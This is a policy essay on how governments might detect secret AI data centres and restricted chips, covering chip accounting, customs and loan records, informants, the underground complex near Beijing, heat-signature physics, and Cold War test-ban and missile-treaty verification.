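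A data centre at an existing power station is harder to detect, because the station already has cooling equipment and gives off heat. Such arrangements can be lawful. EIA describes a Pennsylvania cryptocurrency mine that takes its power directly from the nuclear plant next door, and a bill before the US Congress would require some large data centres to generate all their own electricity. If that became common, on-site generation would not be suspicious in itself.

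### Intercepted communications

People who build or operate a data centre have to communicate about it. A contractor's email might name the ministry paying for the building, or an engineer might tell a colleague which model is being trained. Intercepting either message could reveal the site's purpose, which an image or a load record could not. Intercepted signals from missile tests similarly gave Cold War governments information that photographs of the missiles lacked.

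Scher and Thiergart propose directing cyber operations and communications surveillance at AI developers, data centres and chip producers. They note that governments already use such intelligence but give no example of a data centre being found this way. Builders and equipment suppliers would probably be easier targets than the operator in some cases, since a large project involves many firms and not all of them will have good security.

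Even when encryption hides what a message says, an eavesdropper can often see who contacted whom, when, and how much data they sent. Regular traffic between a remote building and a known AI laboratory could suggest a connection. This would be weaker evidence than a readable message, because the laboratory might be renting the building for ordinary data storage.

### Access to a data centre's network

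Traffic outside a data centre reveals little about training. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the constant exchange of results between GPUs stays on the internal network. They expect outside traffic to consist mainly of occasional transfers, such as downloads of training data and copies of the model. Disconnecting the site from outside networks would remove even that evidence. They infer this from how training works, not from an interception test.

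Someone with physical access might learn more. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that in buildings where several companies rent space for their servers, a tenant or maintenance technician could plant a surveillance device or replace a component with one that sends information elsewhere. Shah is a former national security official at the US Department of Commerce, and Feldman built AI tools for several federal agencies.

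Shah and Feldman are concerned about the theft of American companies' AI models, but a government monitoring an agreement could in principle use the same kind of access to learn who was training what. They do not document such an operation at an AI data centre. They mention that American officials closed a Chinese-owned data facility near a missile base in Wyoming in 2024, but attribute the closure to fear of surveillance rather than a discovered interception. Their argument applies best to shared commercial buildings. A secret government site would be unlikely to rent space to foreign companies, though it might still need outside technicians and imported parts.

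### Electronic emissions

Computing equipment also gives off weak, unintended electromagnetic signals. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that sensors near a suspected site might pick these up, along with noise and vibration from its cooling equipment. They see these measurements as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country, and they do not estimate a detection range.

Distance is the main obstacle. The strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a signal measured 100 metres from a building would be 25 million times weaker at a satellite 500 kilometres away. Metal walls would weaken it further, and signals from thousands of servers would overlap. A sensor close enough to work would probably have to be installed secretly inside the country, which would no longer count as national technical means in the narrow sense.

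### Claims that outsiders cannot test

Governments may have better methods than these authors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the smallest site intelligence agencies could find is hard to estimate from public information. Secrecy also prevents anyone outside the agencies from calculating how often they miss a site or misinterpret a message. By contrast, anyone can compare Epoch AI's cooling estimates with permits.

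Secrecy also makes it harder for one government to accuse another of breaking an agreement. Publishing an intercepted message could reveal which channel the agency was monitoring, and the other side would probably stop using it. The agency could instead use the message to decide where to point a satellite, then show other governments the image. They could judge for themselves whether it showed a large data centre, but they would still have to take the agency's word for the centre's purpose.

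## Restricted chips in China and the tracing of hardware, money and people

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters, without presenting evidence, that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, which American export rules barred from shipment to China. The official added that the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. Satellite images rarely show what type of chip a data centre holds, who uses it or for what purpose, so at least some of the information probably came from elsewhere.

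### The claim about DeepSeek

The official gave no evidence and would not say how the government had learned about the chips or how DeepSeek had obtained them. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek and the US Commerce Department did not respond to Reuters. The Chinese embassy in Washington criticised export controls in general terms, and Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances.

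The location was also vague. Inner Mongolia covers about 1.2 million square kilometres, and the city of Ulanqab alone has attracted dozens of data centre projects.

Journalists had already described how the chips might have reached China. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* put the number at several thousand. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), The Information's unnamed sources said that the chips were first installed in data centres in countries where Nvidia could legally sell them. The sources said that smugglers dismantled the installations after they passed inspection and shipped the chips to China. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* adds that the smugglers reportedly preferred eight-chip servers, which are easier to transport.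 Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of such "phantom data centers".

A site of this size might be hard to detect by satellite. Suppose DeepSeek had 5,000 Blackwell chips rated at about 1 kilowatt each. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, so this one would draw about 10 MW. Clymer's satellite classifier began to miss sites below about that size.

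### Traces of the chips in published models

The official expected DeepSeek to remove any technical signs that it had used American chips. In November 2026, the research group UnemploymentLabs reported finding such signs in six Chinese models released since April, including two from DeepSeek. *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (Mahadik, 2026) identifies the group's leader as Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher.

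The method relies on a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Before training starts, software fills them with random values, and the chip divides this work among its processor cores, so the resulting pattern depends on the number of cores. Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which include the H100, have 132, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. Training leaves some starting values almost unchanged, so researchers can work out which chip layout would have produced them.

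DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations of layout and random seed, the number that starts the random number sequence, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026). He also tested the result on real hardware, where a Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of weights from one DeepSeek model, 445 of them exactly, while an H100 could not reproduce them. This is strong evidence of which chip generated the starting values, though no outside group has fully repeated the hardware tests.

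The study's evidence about training is weaker, because a developer could generate the starting values on one system and train the model on another. The weights also contain no information about where the chips were. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the researchers as cautioning that they had not established the chips' location or whether anyone had broken export rules. DeepSeek could have rented Blackwell chips in another country. The study therefore supports the official's claim about the type of chip, but not the claim about Inner Mongolia.

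The method also requires a developer to publish its weights. A government training a secret model would have no reason to do that.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Chip accounting starts with production. Analysts estimate how many AI chips exist, subtract those whose owners they can name, and treat the remainder as a rough ceiling on hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's data:

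- Chips produced = 20.2 million
- Chips traced to a named company = 15.7 million
- Remainder = 4.5 million, of which about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to others

Koopmanschap and Barten expect analysts could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

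These figures are given as numbers of chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, about 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. A Blackwell chip counts as more than two H100-equivalents, so a million H100-equivalents could be fewer than half a million Blackwell chips.

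The ceiling is very high in either unit. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations over 100 days needs about 29,000 H100s, so a million could carry out 34 such runs at once. The total also changes quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported just over 15 million in January, about a quarter less than the total Koopmanschap and Barten used. If the untraced share stays the same, the ceiling rises as more chips are delivered.

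The word "traced" also suggests more precision than the data have. Epoch AI estimates total sales from chip makers' revenue, average prices and analysts' reports, divides them among the major owners, and puts the rest under "Other", rather than following each of the 15.7 million chips to its owner. Its estimate for Google's own chips alone runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a spread of 1.4 million, which is more than the one million that Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the ceiling.

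Smuggling also complicates the calculation. If a data centre in Malaysia buys 5,000 chips and later sends them to China, the accounts may still list them under the original buyer. A hidden cluster could therefore contain chips that analysts believe they have traced, and could in principle be larger than the remainder. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure is best treated as a rough guide to how much computing power is missing from the accounts.

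### Owner, location and user

Even correctly identifying who owns the hardware does not show where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that Epoch AI could name the owners of 78% of the world's AI computing capacity when its catalogue of sites covered only 15%.

The owner may not be the user either. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. The Chinese company Tencent uses Blackwell chips owned by the Japanese company Datasection in a data centre near Osaka, according to a *Financial Times* investigation retold in ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*. A Tokyo firm acts as intermediary, and Datasection refers publicly only to a "large customer". Even a complete trace of the chips would lead an analyst only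 to a Japanese owner and a Japanese building, not to Tencent.

The US government has had trouble keeping track of such arrangements. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports concerns that Chinese companies had bought the chips through overseas subsidiaries. In August 2026 an American agency was still mapping how Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil (ChinaTechNews, *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026). Licence applications should give officials more information about the buyers, but a licensed buyer can still resell or rent out its chips.

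### Chips made in China

Chip accounting works best when there are few producers and they are willing to share information. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The United States could ask these companies for production figures without entering China.

It could not expect the same help from Huawei or its Chinese suppliers. Epoch AI includes Huawei's AI chips in its totals but has to estimate their number from outside. If a Chinese factory made 300,000 more chips than analysts believed, the production total and the apparent maximum number of hidden chips would both be 300,000 too low, and analysts could not detect the error from the accounts.

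Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody could currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because such factories are too large and complex. That seems right, but the state could instead understate the output of a known factory. Satellite images might show that the factory was operating, but not how many working chips it produced.

For now, most Chinese developers seem to prefer foreign chips for their largest training runs. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) concludes from job adverts that Chinese labs often use domestic chips to run finished models but rarely to train large ones from scratch. There are exceptions, such as Zhipu, which says it trained an image-generation model entirely on domestic chips. If training on domestic chips becomes more common, observers will learn less from counting foreign chips.

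Developers' own disclosures are of little help in tracing chips. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's platform and found no public indication of the training chips for more than 40% of them.

### Customs, loan and procurement records

Moving chips into a country and paying for them creates records that can link a particular chip to a particular address, which a national count cannot do. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg investigation from November 2026, shows how reporters found restricted chips at a data centre in Shanghai. Huang founded Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American authorities are investigating over possible smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bloomberg has no evidence that the company diverted chips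 to the site.

The reporters' best lead was a 96 million yuan loan to a Chinese firm, which had offered a server rack as collateral. The lender's filing gave the rack's serial number, and the reporters entered it in a public warranty database. The database listed the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, and gave a model name matching a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought the rack, so the reporters could not trace it further.

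A second lead came from a customs record, which showed that another firm linked to the site received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia in May 2025. The paperwork listed the goods as "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers and the price was $264,108 each. That price is too high for a storage chassis but about right for a server with Hopper chips. The shipment probably contained restricted chips, but the record does not prove it.

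The shipment would have contained about 42 servers, or roughly 330 chips at eight per server. A cluster of 29,000 chips would need almost 90 shipments of that size, and each would give customs officers or data companies another chance to notice a wrong description or an odd price. A smuggler who needs only a few hundred chips may have to get only one shipment through.

Larger payments are also easier to notice. ServerNews reports that Datasection expected to pay $521 million for 10,000 Blackwell chips for a site in Sydney. A private company would probably need banks or investors to finance a purchase that large, and an intelligence agency might be able to trace the payments. A government could pay from a secret budget without borrowing. Even in Shanghai, the filings covered only the hardware that firms had offered as collateral, a small part of what the site's operators planned to install.

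Procurement records can reveal a project before the equipment arrives. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes how Bloomberg used investment documents, tenders and company filings to identify planned sites, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai. About 80,500 of the chips were for one state-owned data centre in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. At 1.4 kW per chip, that site would need about 113 MW, enough to make a satellite search of the county worthwhile.

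These documents recorded intentions, and the developers might never obtain the chips. But the documents specified the type of chip, and satellite images could show whether anyone had built the site. The Shanghai construction plans gave a ratio of processing power to energy that Chinese chips would have great difficulty meeting, so the reporters could infer that the operators wanted foreign ones.

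The operators in Shanghai were evading American law and apparently had less reason to hide the chips from Chinese lenders and regulators. A government hiding its own project could keep tenders, loan filings and permits secret.

### Specialists, informants and whistleblowers

A hidden project also needs people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that probably thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to leading AI development. An intelligence agency could try to follow many of them through job changes, publications and conferences. If several experts in large-scale training left their companies in the same month and stopped publishing, analysts would have reason to ask where they had gone.

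Job adverts are another source. One of the Shanghai firms had advertised for engineers to work half a kilometre from the data centre on H100 and H200 chips, both of which are restricted. Adverts can show what skills an employer wants and sometimes what hardware it has, but not how many chips there are. A secret project could also avoid advertising by recruiting through personal contacts.

The paper warns that tracking people may yield fewer leads as AI systems take over more of the research. A project that needs 50 specialists rather than 500 has fewer people whose job changes and conference attendance can be tracked, and AI systems don't produce these signs.

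Informants and whistleblowers can explain a site's purpose directly, as defectors from weapons programmes have done. The paper suggests anonymous reporting channels, financial rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Its model is a US programme for reporting financial misconduct, which pays 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. That programme protects people who report to their own government. Someone reporting a secret state project to a foreign power could face a long prison sentence or worse, so far fewer people would probably come forward.

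The number of people who know the secret matters as much as the reward. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table uses invented values of *p*.

| People who know | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 500 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 99% | Almost 100% |

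If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking, a project known to 5,000 people would almost certainly leak, while one known to 50 probably would not. The formula overstates the chance of a leak because it treats people's decisions as independent. The same security service may frighten all of them, and one arrest can silence the rest. Many of the 5,000 may also know too little to be useful. An electrician could report a large new building without knowing that anyone was training a model inside.

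Chip dealers, shippers, lenders, builders and cooling engineers also each know something about a site, and large sites need more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect human sources, like satellite images, to be less effective for smaller facilities. Both methods fail for partly the same reason, so informants are a less reliable backup for finding small sites than they might seem. They are more useful for a medium-sized site in an ordinary-looking building, which may employ hundreds of people but have nothing unusual on its roof.

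Rewards would also attract false reports, so an agency would have to check each tip against other evidence.

### Whether to track chips before buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that an AI agreement should rely mainly on tracking chips and their supply chain rather than on finding secret data centres, which they think may be hard to detect. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate, since a building is a problem only if it contains them. The supply chain is narrow, so monitors would have only a few factories to watch.

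Their other reason is distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run. A million H100s split among 200 such sites would use about 7 MW at each. If Koopmanschap and Barten are right, satellites can't reliably detect data centres that small, so a search for large buildings might find none of them. An accurate count of chips would still show that a million were missing.

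Scher and Thiergart propose locating every AI chip at one point in time, either at the factory or through declarations and inspections, and monitoring it from then on. Inspectors could install cameras to check that no chips leave a declared data centre. Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Osaka within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it and cannot be in China. The answer must come with a secret digital key stored in the chip, and someone who extracted the key could fake the location. The Decoder cites a Reuters report that Nvidia was developing a location feature for Blackwell and later chips.

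Continuous tracking would address the problem the DeepSeek reports describe, in which chips passed an inspection and then left the building. But most of it goes beyond national technical means, because cameras and inspections need the host state's consent and location reporting needs chips designed for it. A government acting alone could monitor sales, shipments and factories in friendly countries. It could then estimate how many foreign chips might have reached a rival, but it could not confirm where they were.

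The main objection to tracking new chips is that it doesn't cover those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as a separate problem, which an agreement would face from its first day. A state could declare most of its chips and keep the rest secret. Without a reliable list of earlier sales, inspectors could count only the chips they were shown. Finding the others would require the same satellites, records and informants that Scher and Thiergart hoped to rely on less.

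A hidden stock of chips would at least stop growing if tracking worked, and some of the chips would break down each year. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model, so the same chips could become more of a threat over time. Whether the threat would grow or shrink depends on how fast algorithms improve, which their paper does not estimate.

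Scher and Thiergart's priority is sound for future chips, at least while most of them come from a few factories outside China. They also recommend monitoring data centres, and the chips already in circulation are a good reason to do so. If governments delay tracking new chips, they will have more untracked chips to find later.

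## The underground complex near Beijing

Some of those untracked chips could in principle run underground, where satellites can't photograph the building around them. Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, has suggested that China could be preparing a secret AI data centre at an enormous construction site southwest of Beijing. US intelligence believes the site will be a wartime command centre. Commercial satellite images show the digging clearly, but not what the site is for.

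### What the images show

The *Financial Times* reported on the site on 30 January 2025. Report.az's *China building huge new wartime military command center in Beijing* (2025), which reproduces the start of the article, gives the site's area as roughly 1,500 acres (6 square kilometres) and says major construction began in mid-2024. The site is 30 kilometres from the capital. Some intelligence analysts call it "Beijing Military City".

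The images, from the American company Planet Labs, showed deep holes that military experts inferred would house hardened bunkers for China's military leaders. Renny Babiarz, a former imagery analyst at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, counted more than 100 cranes across five square kilometres. Next Wave Wire's *Satellite Photos Renew Scrutiny of China’s ‘Military City’* (2026) quotes him describing "several possible underground facilities linked via possible underground passageways". He said he would need more information for a full assessment. His caution is reasonable, because a hole for a bunker can look much like one for a deep basement.

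Press reports often describe the site as ten times the size of the Pentagon. This figure seems to come from comparing the land area of the whole site with the Pentagon's floor space, which is about 0.6 square kilometres, so it gives little indication of how large the finished buildings will be.

Images taken in February and March 2025 by Maxar, another American satellite company, show rapid construction but no obvious military activity, according to Next Wave Wire's *Beijing’s Vast New ‘Military City’ Draws Scrutiny From Washington* (2026). Al Jazeera's *مدينة عسكرية قرب بكين.. صور ترصد توسع مجمع قيادي صيني ضخم* (2026) compares images from January 2023 and May 2026, and in the later ones large concrete structures have replaced villages and farmland. Planet's images from January to April 2026 show roofs going onto several central blocks, and fewer cranes by 1 April. Al Jazeera puts the area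 at 7.4 square kilometres, so either the site has grown or Al Jazeera's analysts drew the boundary differently.

Once the roofs are closed, analysts will have to rely on whatever equipment the builders install outside.

### The case for a command centre

The main argument comes from a former senior US intelligence official, who told the *Financial Times* that the Chinese military's headquarters in central Beijing is fairly new but was not designed as a secure command centre. The main secure command centre is in the Western Hills, northeast of the new complex, and dates from the Cold War. The official thought the size and "partially buried characteristics" of the new complex suggested that it would replace the Western Hills centre, according to Global Construction Review's *China building ‘doomsday fortress’ 10 times bigger than Pentagon*.

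China has military bunkers near Beijing. *Yuquan Shan Mountain* (Pike, 2000) gives coordinates for an underground command facility in the Western Hills. According to Asia Times, Chinese state television reported in 2017 that the military's command headquarters there was 100 metres underground, a depth that an overhead photograph could not have shown.

Reporters who visited the new site found signs banning drones and photography, and a shopkeeper called it a military area. Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon* also mentions a checkpoint and closed hiking trails. AsiaNews' *A military command centre 10 times larger than the Pentagon* (2025) reports that the site had no showrooms for buyers and that there were no official references to the project on the Chinese internet, though a commercial development would normally have both. These details suggest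 a sensitive government project, but they are consistent with many kinds.

Some specialists have doubts about the bunkers. Hsu Yen-chi, a researcher at a Taipei think tank, thought the project looked more like an administrative complex or a large training base. El Cronista's *China está construyendo un complejo militar diez veces más grande* reports that other experts questioned whether the area was suitable for underground bunkers. Even Dennis Wilder, a former head of China analysis at the CIA, began his comments on the bunker with "if confirmed". The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not aware of the details.

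A command centre is still the most likely explanation. Several current and former officials support it, and they may have seen intercepts or other intelligence that the public has not. But outsiders can check their conclusion only against the holes, the guards and the lack of publicity.

### Webster's suggestion

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster accepts that the site is probably a hardened command centre, but argues that it might also, or even mainly, hide a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He wrote the essay after appearing on a War on the Rocks podcast, apparently *Will Slow and Steady Win the AI Race with China?* (August 2025).

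Webster argues that the site would suit such a project. A military purpose would explain the heavy security and give China a plausible cover story. The site has plenty of land, with room to expand over a nearby golf course. Qinglong Lake, next to the site, could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. He also thinks AGI developers would want one huge campus, because communication delays between distant sites slow training.

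Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, and describes his own search as preliminary and non-specialist. He adds that China would try to conceal any evidence. That may be true, but a lack of evidence still doesn't support his suggestion, which remains a hypothesis. Nobody has published an image, document or witness account showing AI chips there.

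The guards, deep excavations and secrecy that Webster lists are weak evidence for a data centre, because a command centre would have them too. The size of the site is also weak evidence. At the density that Koopmanschap and Barten assume, a 100 MW data centre would need about 20,000 square metres, or 0.3% of the land. Webster compares the site with Meta's planned campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, which he puts at 92 acres, but that figure matches the planned floor space of Meta's buildings, and the land around them is many times larger.

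His point about a single campus is stronger, because distance between sites does slow training. But a government that cared most about secrecy might accept the delays and divide the work among smaller sites, as Scher and Thiergart warn.

### Getting the heat out

Burying a data centre hides the building, but its operators must still bring the heat to the surface. They have three practical ways to do this.

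Warming a kilogram of water by 1 °C takes about 4,190 joules, so warming it by 10 °C takes 41,900. Evaporating a kilogram takes far more, about 2.4 million joules. A kilogram of air takes only about 1,000 joules per degree. For 100 MW, or 100 million joules per second, the required flows are:

| Cooling method | Flow needed for 100 MW | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|
| Water warmed by 10 °C | 2.4 cubic metres per second | Intake and outlet pipes, a warm patch in a lake or river |
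| Evaporating water | 3,600 cubic metres per day | Cooling towers or large vents, plumes of mist in cold weather |
| Air warmed by 10 °C | 8,300 cubic metres per second | Large ventilation shafts and fans |

The rock around the hall can't replace these methods, because heat would spread only a few metres through it during a 100-day training run. For the same reason, the ground above a hall 30 metres down would take decades to warm noticeably. A thermal image of that ground would show nothing unusual, so an analyst would have to look for the places where the warm water or air comes out.

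An underground reservoir would absorb the complex's heat only temporarily. A million cubic metres of water, enough to fill 400 Olympic swimming pools, would warm by 10 °C in about five days.

A lake works better because it loses heat to the air. Webster is right that it could mask the heat "to a degree", but a large data centre would probably still leave a trace. Suppose a lake covers one square kilometre and each square metre sheds an extra 30 watts for every degree that the surface warms. To remove 100 MW, the whole surface would have to be about 3 °C warmer than usual, and the water near the outlet would be warmer still. In winter, when lakes around Beijing freeze, the outflow could keep a patch free of ice, which would be visible even in an ordinary photograph.

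The need for cooling also conflicts with protection against a nuclear attack. If air in the ventilation shafts moved at 10 metres per second, removing 100 MW of heat would require shafts with a combined opening of about 830 square metres. Bunker designers want few openings and the ability to seal them. The military could avoid the problem by putting the computers in ordinary surface buildings, but then analysts could look for chillers in the usual way. Heat is much less of a problem for an underground uranium enrichment plant such as Iran's at Fordow, which can run on a few megawatts.

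### Water, power and spoil

The other supplies are easier to explain away at a large base. Evaporating 3,600 cubic metres of water a day would use about as much as a town of 20,000 people, and a military headquarters might have thousands of staff. Builders could bury the power cables, though an analyst might still notice the trench during construction.

To build a hall with a floor of 20,000 square metres and a height of 10 metres, builders would have to dig out 200,000 cubic metres of rock. Broken rock takes up perhaps 50% more space than solid rock, so removing it would take about 20,000 truckloads of 15 cubic metres. That much spoil (excavated rock and earth) would be good evidence of a large underground space at an isolated mountain, but it would be much less noticeable near Beijing. If builders dug 10 metres down under only 5% of the site, they would remove about 3 million cubic metres,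 and the data hall would account for less than 7% of it.

### Sensing through the ground

Geophysical MASINT detects vibrations, magnetic fields and small changes in gravity. These signals pass through rock, but most weaken quickly with distance.

The hall has less mass than the rock that used to fill it, so gravity directly above it is slightly weaker. If the centre of the 200,000-cubic-metre hall were 50 metres below the surface, the reduction would be about half a millionth of normal gravity, which a surveyor with a good portable instrument could measure easily. At a satellite 500 kilometres up, the effect would be roughly 40 million times weaker, far too small to detect.

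Seismometers have a longer range during construction, when they can detect large blasts from tens of kilometres away or more, although quarries and road builders also use explosives. Once the site is running, nearby sensors could detect the constant frequencies of its pumps and fans, but road tunnels and command bunkers also have ventilation fans. Magnetic sensors can detect heavy currents and large pieces of steel, but usually have to be even closer.

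Satellite radar interferometry compares radar images taken on different dates to measure how far the ground has moved. It can detect movements of less than a centimetre, so it may reveal the ground sinking over a new tunnel. It works only where the surface otherwise stays much the same. At the Beijing site, excavators and new buildings would spoil the comparison, but a tunnel extending from the site beneath undisturbed land might show up.

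All of these methods are better at revealing a space or a machine than its purpose, and most need sensors near the site.

### Evidence that would help to settle the question

Analysts needed only commercial images to follow a 6-square-kilometre excavation with 100 cranes. In May 2026, nearly two years after major work began, Next Wave Wire reported that nobody had verified the site's purpose. Better images of the excavation are unlikely to reveal its purpose, so analysts would have to look for evidence expected under only one of the two explanations.

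| Observation | If it is only a command centre | If it also holds a 100 MW AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, secrecy and deep excavation | Expected | Expected |
| Many chillers running on summer days | Plausible for a complex this large | Expected |
| About 100 MW of heat on winter nights | Unlikely | Expected |
| Warm water entering the lake all year | Unlikely in large amounts | Expected if the lake cools the site |
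| Deliveries of tens of thousands of AI chips | Unlikely | Expected |

Summer cooling is poor evidence of a data centre because offices need it too. At roughly 100 watts per square metre, a million square metres of offices would need 100 MW of cooling on a hot day. They would need hardly any on a January night, when a data centre would still give off nearly as much heat as in summer.

If the complex were finished and several winters passed without any such heat, Webster's idea would become much less likely, at least for a data centre of that size. It is too early to apply this test. Builders usually install cooling equipment and substations after the roof, so their absence in early 2026 would mean little. A small amount of heat would not settle the matter either, since any modern command centre has computers. Even 100 MW of winter heat would show only that the site held a lot of computing,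 so analysts would still need chip records, an intercept or a human source to link it to AI.

### Other reasons to build underground

In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf, which gave governments elsewhere a reason to protect their own data centres with concrete or rock, whether or not they intend to break an agreement. Chinese military thinking already supports this kind of protection. Qian Qihu, an engineer who led the design of China's nuclear-resistant bunkers, said in 2022 that because China would not fire first, it had to be able to survive an enemy's first attack. Chinese leaders could apply the same reasoning to AI data centres if they came to see them as strategic assets.

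Protection against drones also takes much less digging than protection against nuclear weapons. A thick roof might be enough for the data hall, while the chillers and transformers stayed outside, where analysts could still count them. A government could both bury the hall and declare it. If monitors treated every hardened data centre as a suspected violation, they would accuse states that had declared their sites and only wanted to protect them from attack.

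## Test bans and missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union

A government that suspected a secret AI project at a site like the one near Beijing would want to send inspectors, and its rival would want to keep them out. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for decades over inspections, first of nuclear tests and later of missiles. When they couldn't agree on visits, they limited only what they could monitor from outside.

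### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the two governments were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Each could usually detect the other's atmospheric tests from abroad, but underground tests were harder to monitor because seismographs could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake makes two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the two usually produce different seismic waves. But the waves from a small explosion are weak by the time they reach another country, and background noise can hide the differences.

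Settling whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test required an on-site inspection. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on monitoring AI, recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year while the United States asked for seven. In an earlier letter to Khrushchev, President Kennedy wrote that the United States had reduced its request from between 12 and 20 inspections to between eight and ten.

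Kennedy also denied that his negotiator, Arthur Dean, had mentioned any lower number to the Soviet side. The misunderstanding persisted. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Washington told its ambassador in April 1963 to explain, if asked, that it had never meant to suggest it would accept only two to four inspections. A press report that month, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, describes a new Western plan believed to average slightly more than four inspections a year. Khrushchev had just hinted that he might withdraw his own offer.

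The figures of three and seven inspections were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept. Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. Inspections were also an opportunity for espionage. To see how useful either number would be in a hypothetical case, suppose that seismographs record 20 doubtful events in a year, inspectors choose among them at random, and they always recognise the site of a test.

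| Secret tests among the 20 events | Chance of catching at least one with three inspections | With seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 5 | 60% | 92% |

A country that needed only one test would probably escape under either quota, but one that needed five would run a serious risk even with three inspections.

The negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban. In August 1963, the two governments and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only kind that seemed to require inspections, and both sides continued testing underground.

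### What the 1972 agreements counted

In 1972, the two governments avoided the question of inspections by limiting weapons that satellites could count. The Interim Agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, which were silos on land and tubes on submarines, for five years. A silo is a concrete-lined shaft under a heavy door, and digging one takes long enough for satellites to photograph the work many times.

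The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, and photographs could not show the number. Both countries then fitted more warheads to each missile, adding thousands to their arsenals while the number of launchers stayed within the limits. A limit on a data centre's power use would have a similar weakness, because better chips do more computation with the same power.

The second agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defences against long-range missiles. It allowed each country two defended areas, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles in each. A 1974 protocol cut the number of areas to one. The limit on interceptors applied only to those at launch sites. The Los Angeles Times' 1985 article *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* notes that nobody could know how many more a country had built without visiting its factories and storage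 sites.

The treaty also restricted large radars, which take years to build and which a nationwide missile defence would need. A country could build new early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outwards. Radars there could detect an attack but were poorly placed to guide interceptors over the interior. Analysts could check a radar's location and direction in a photograph.

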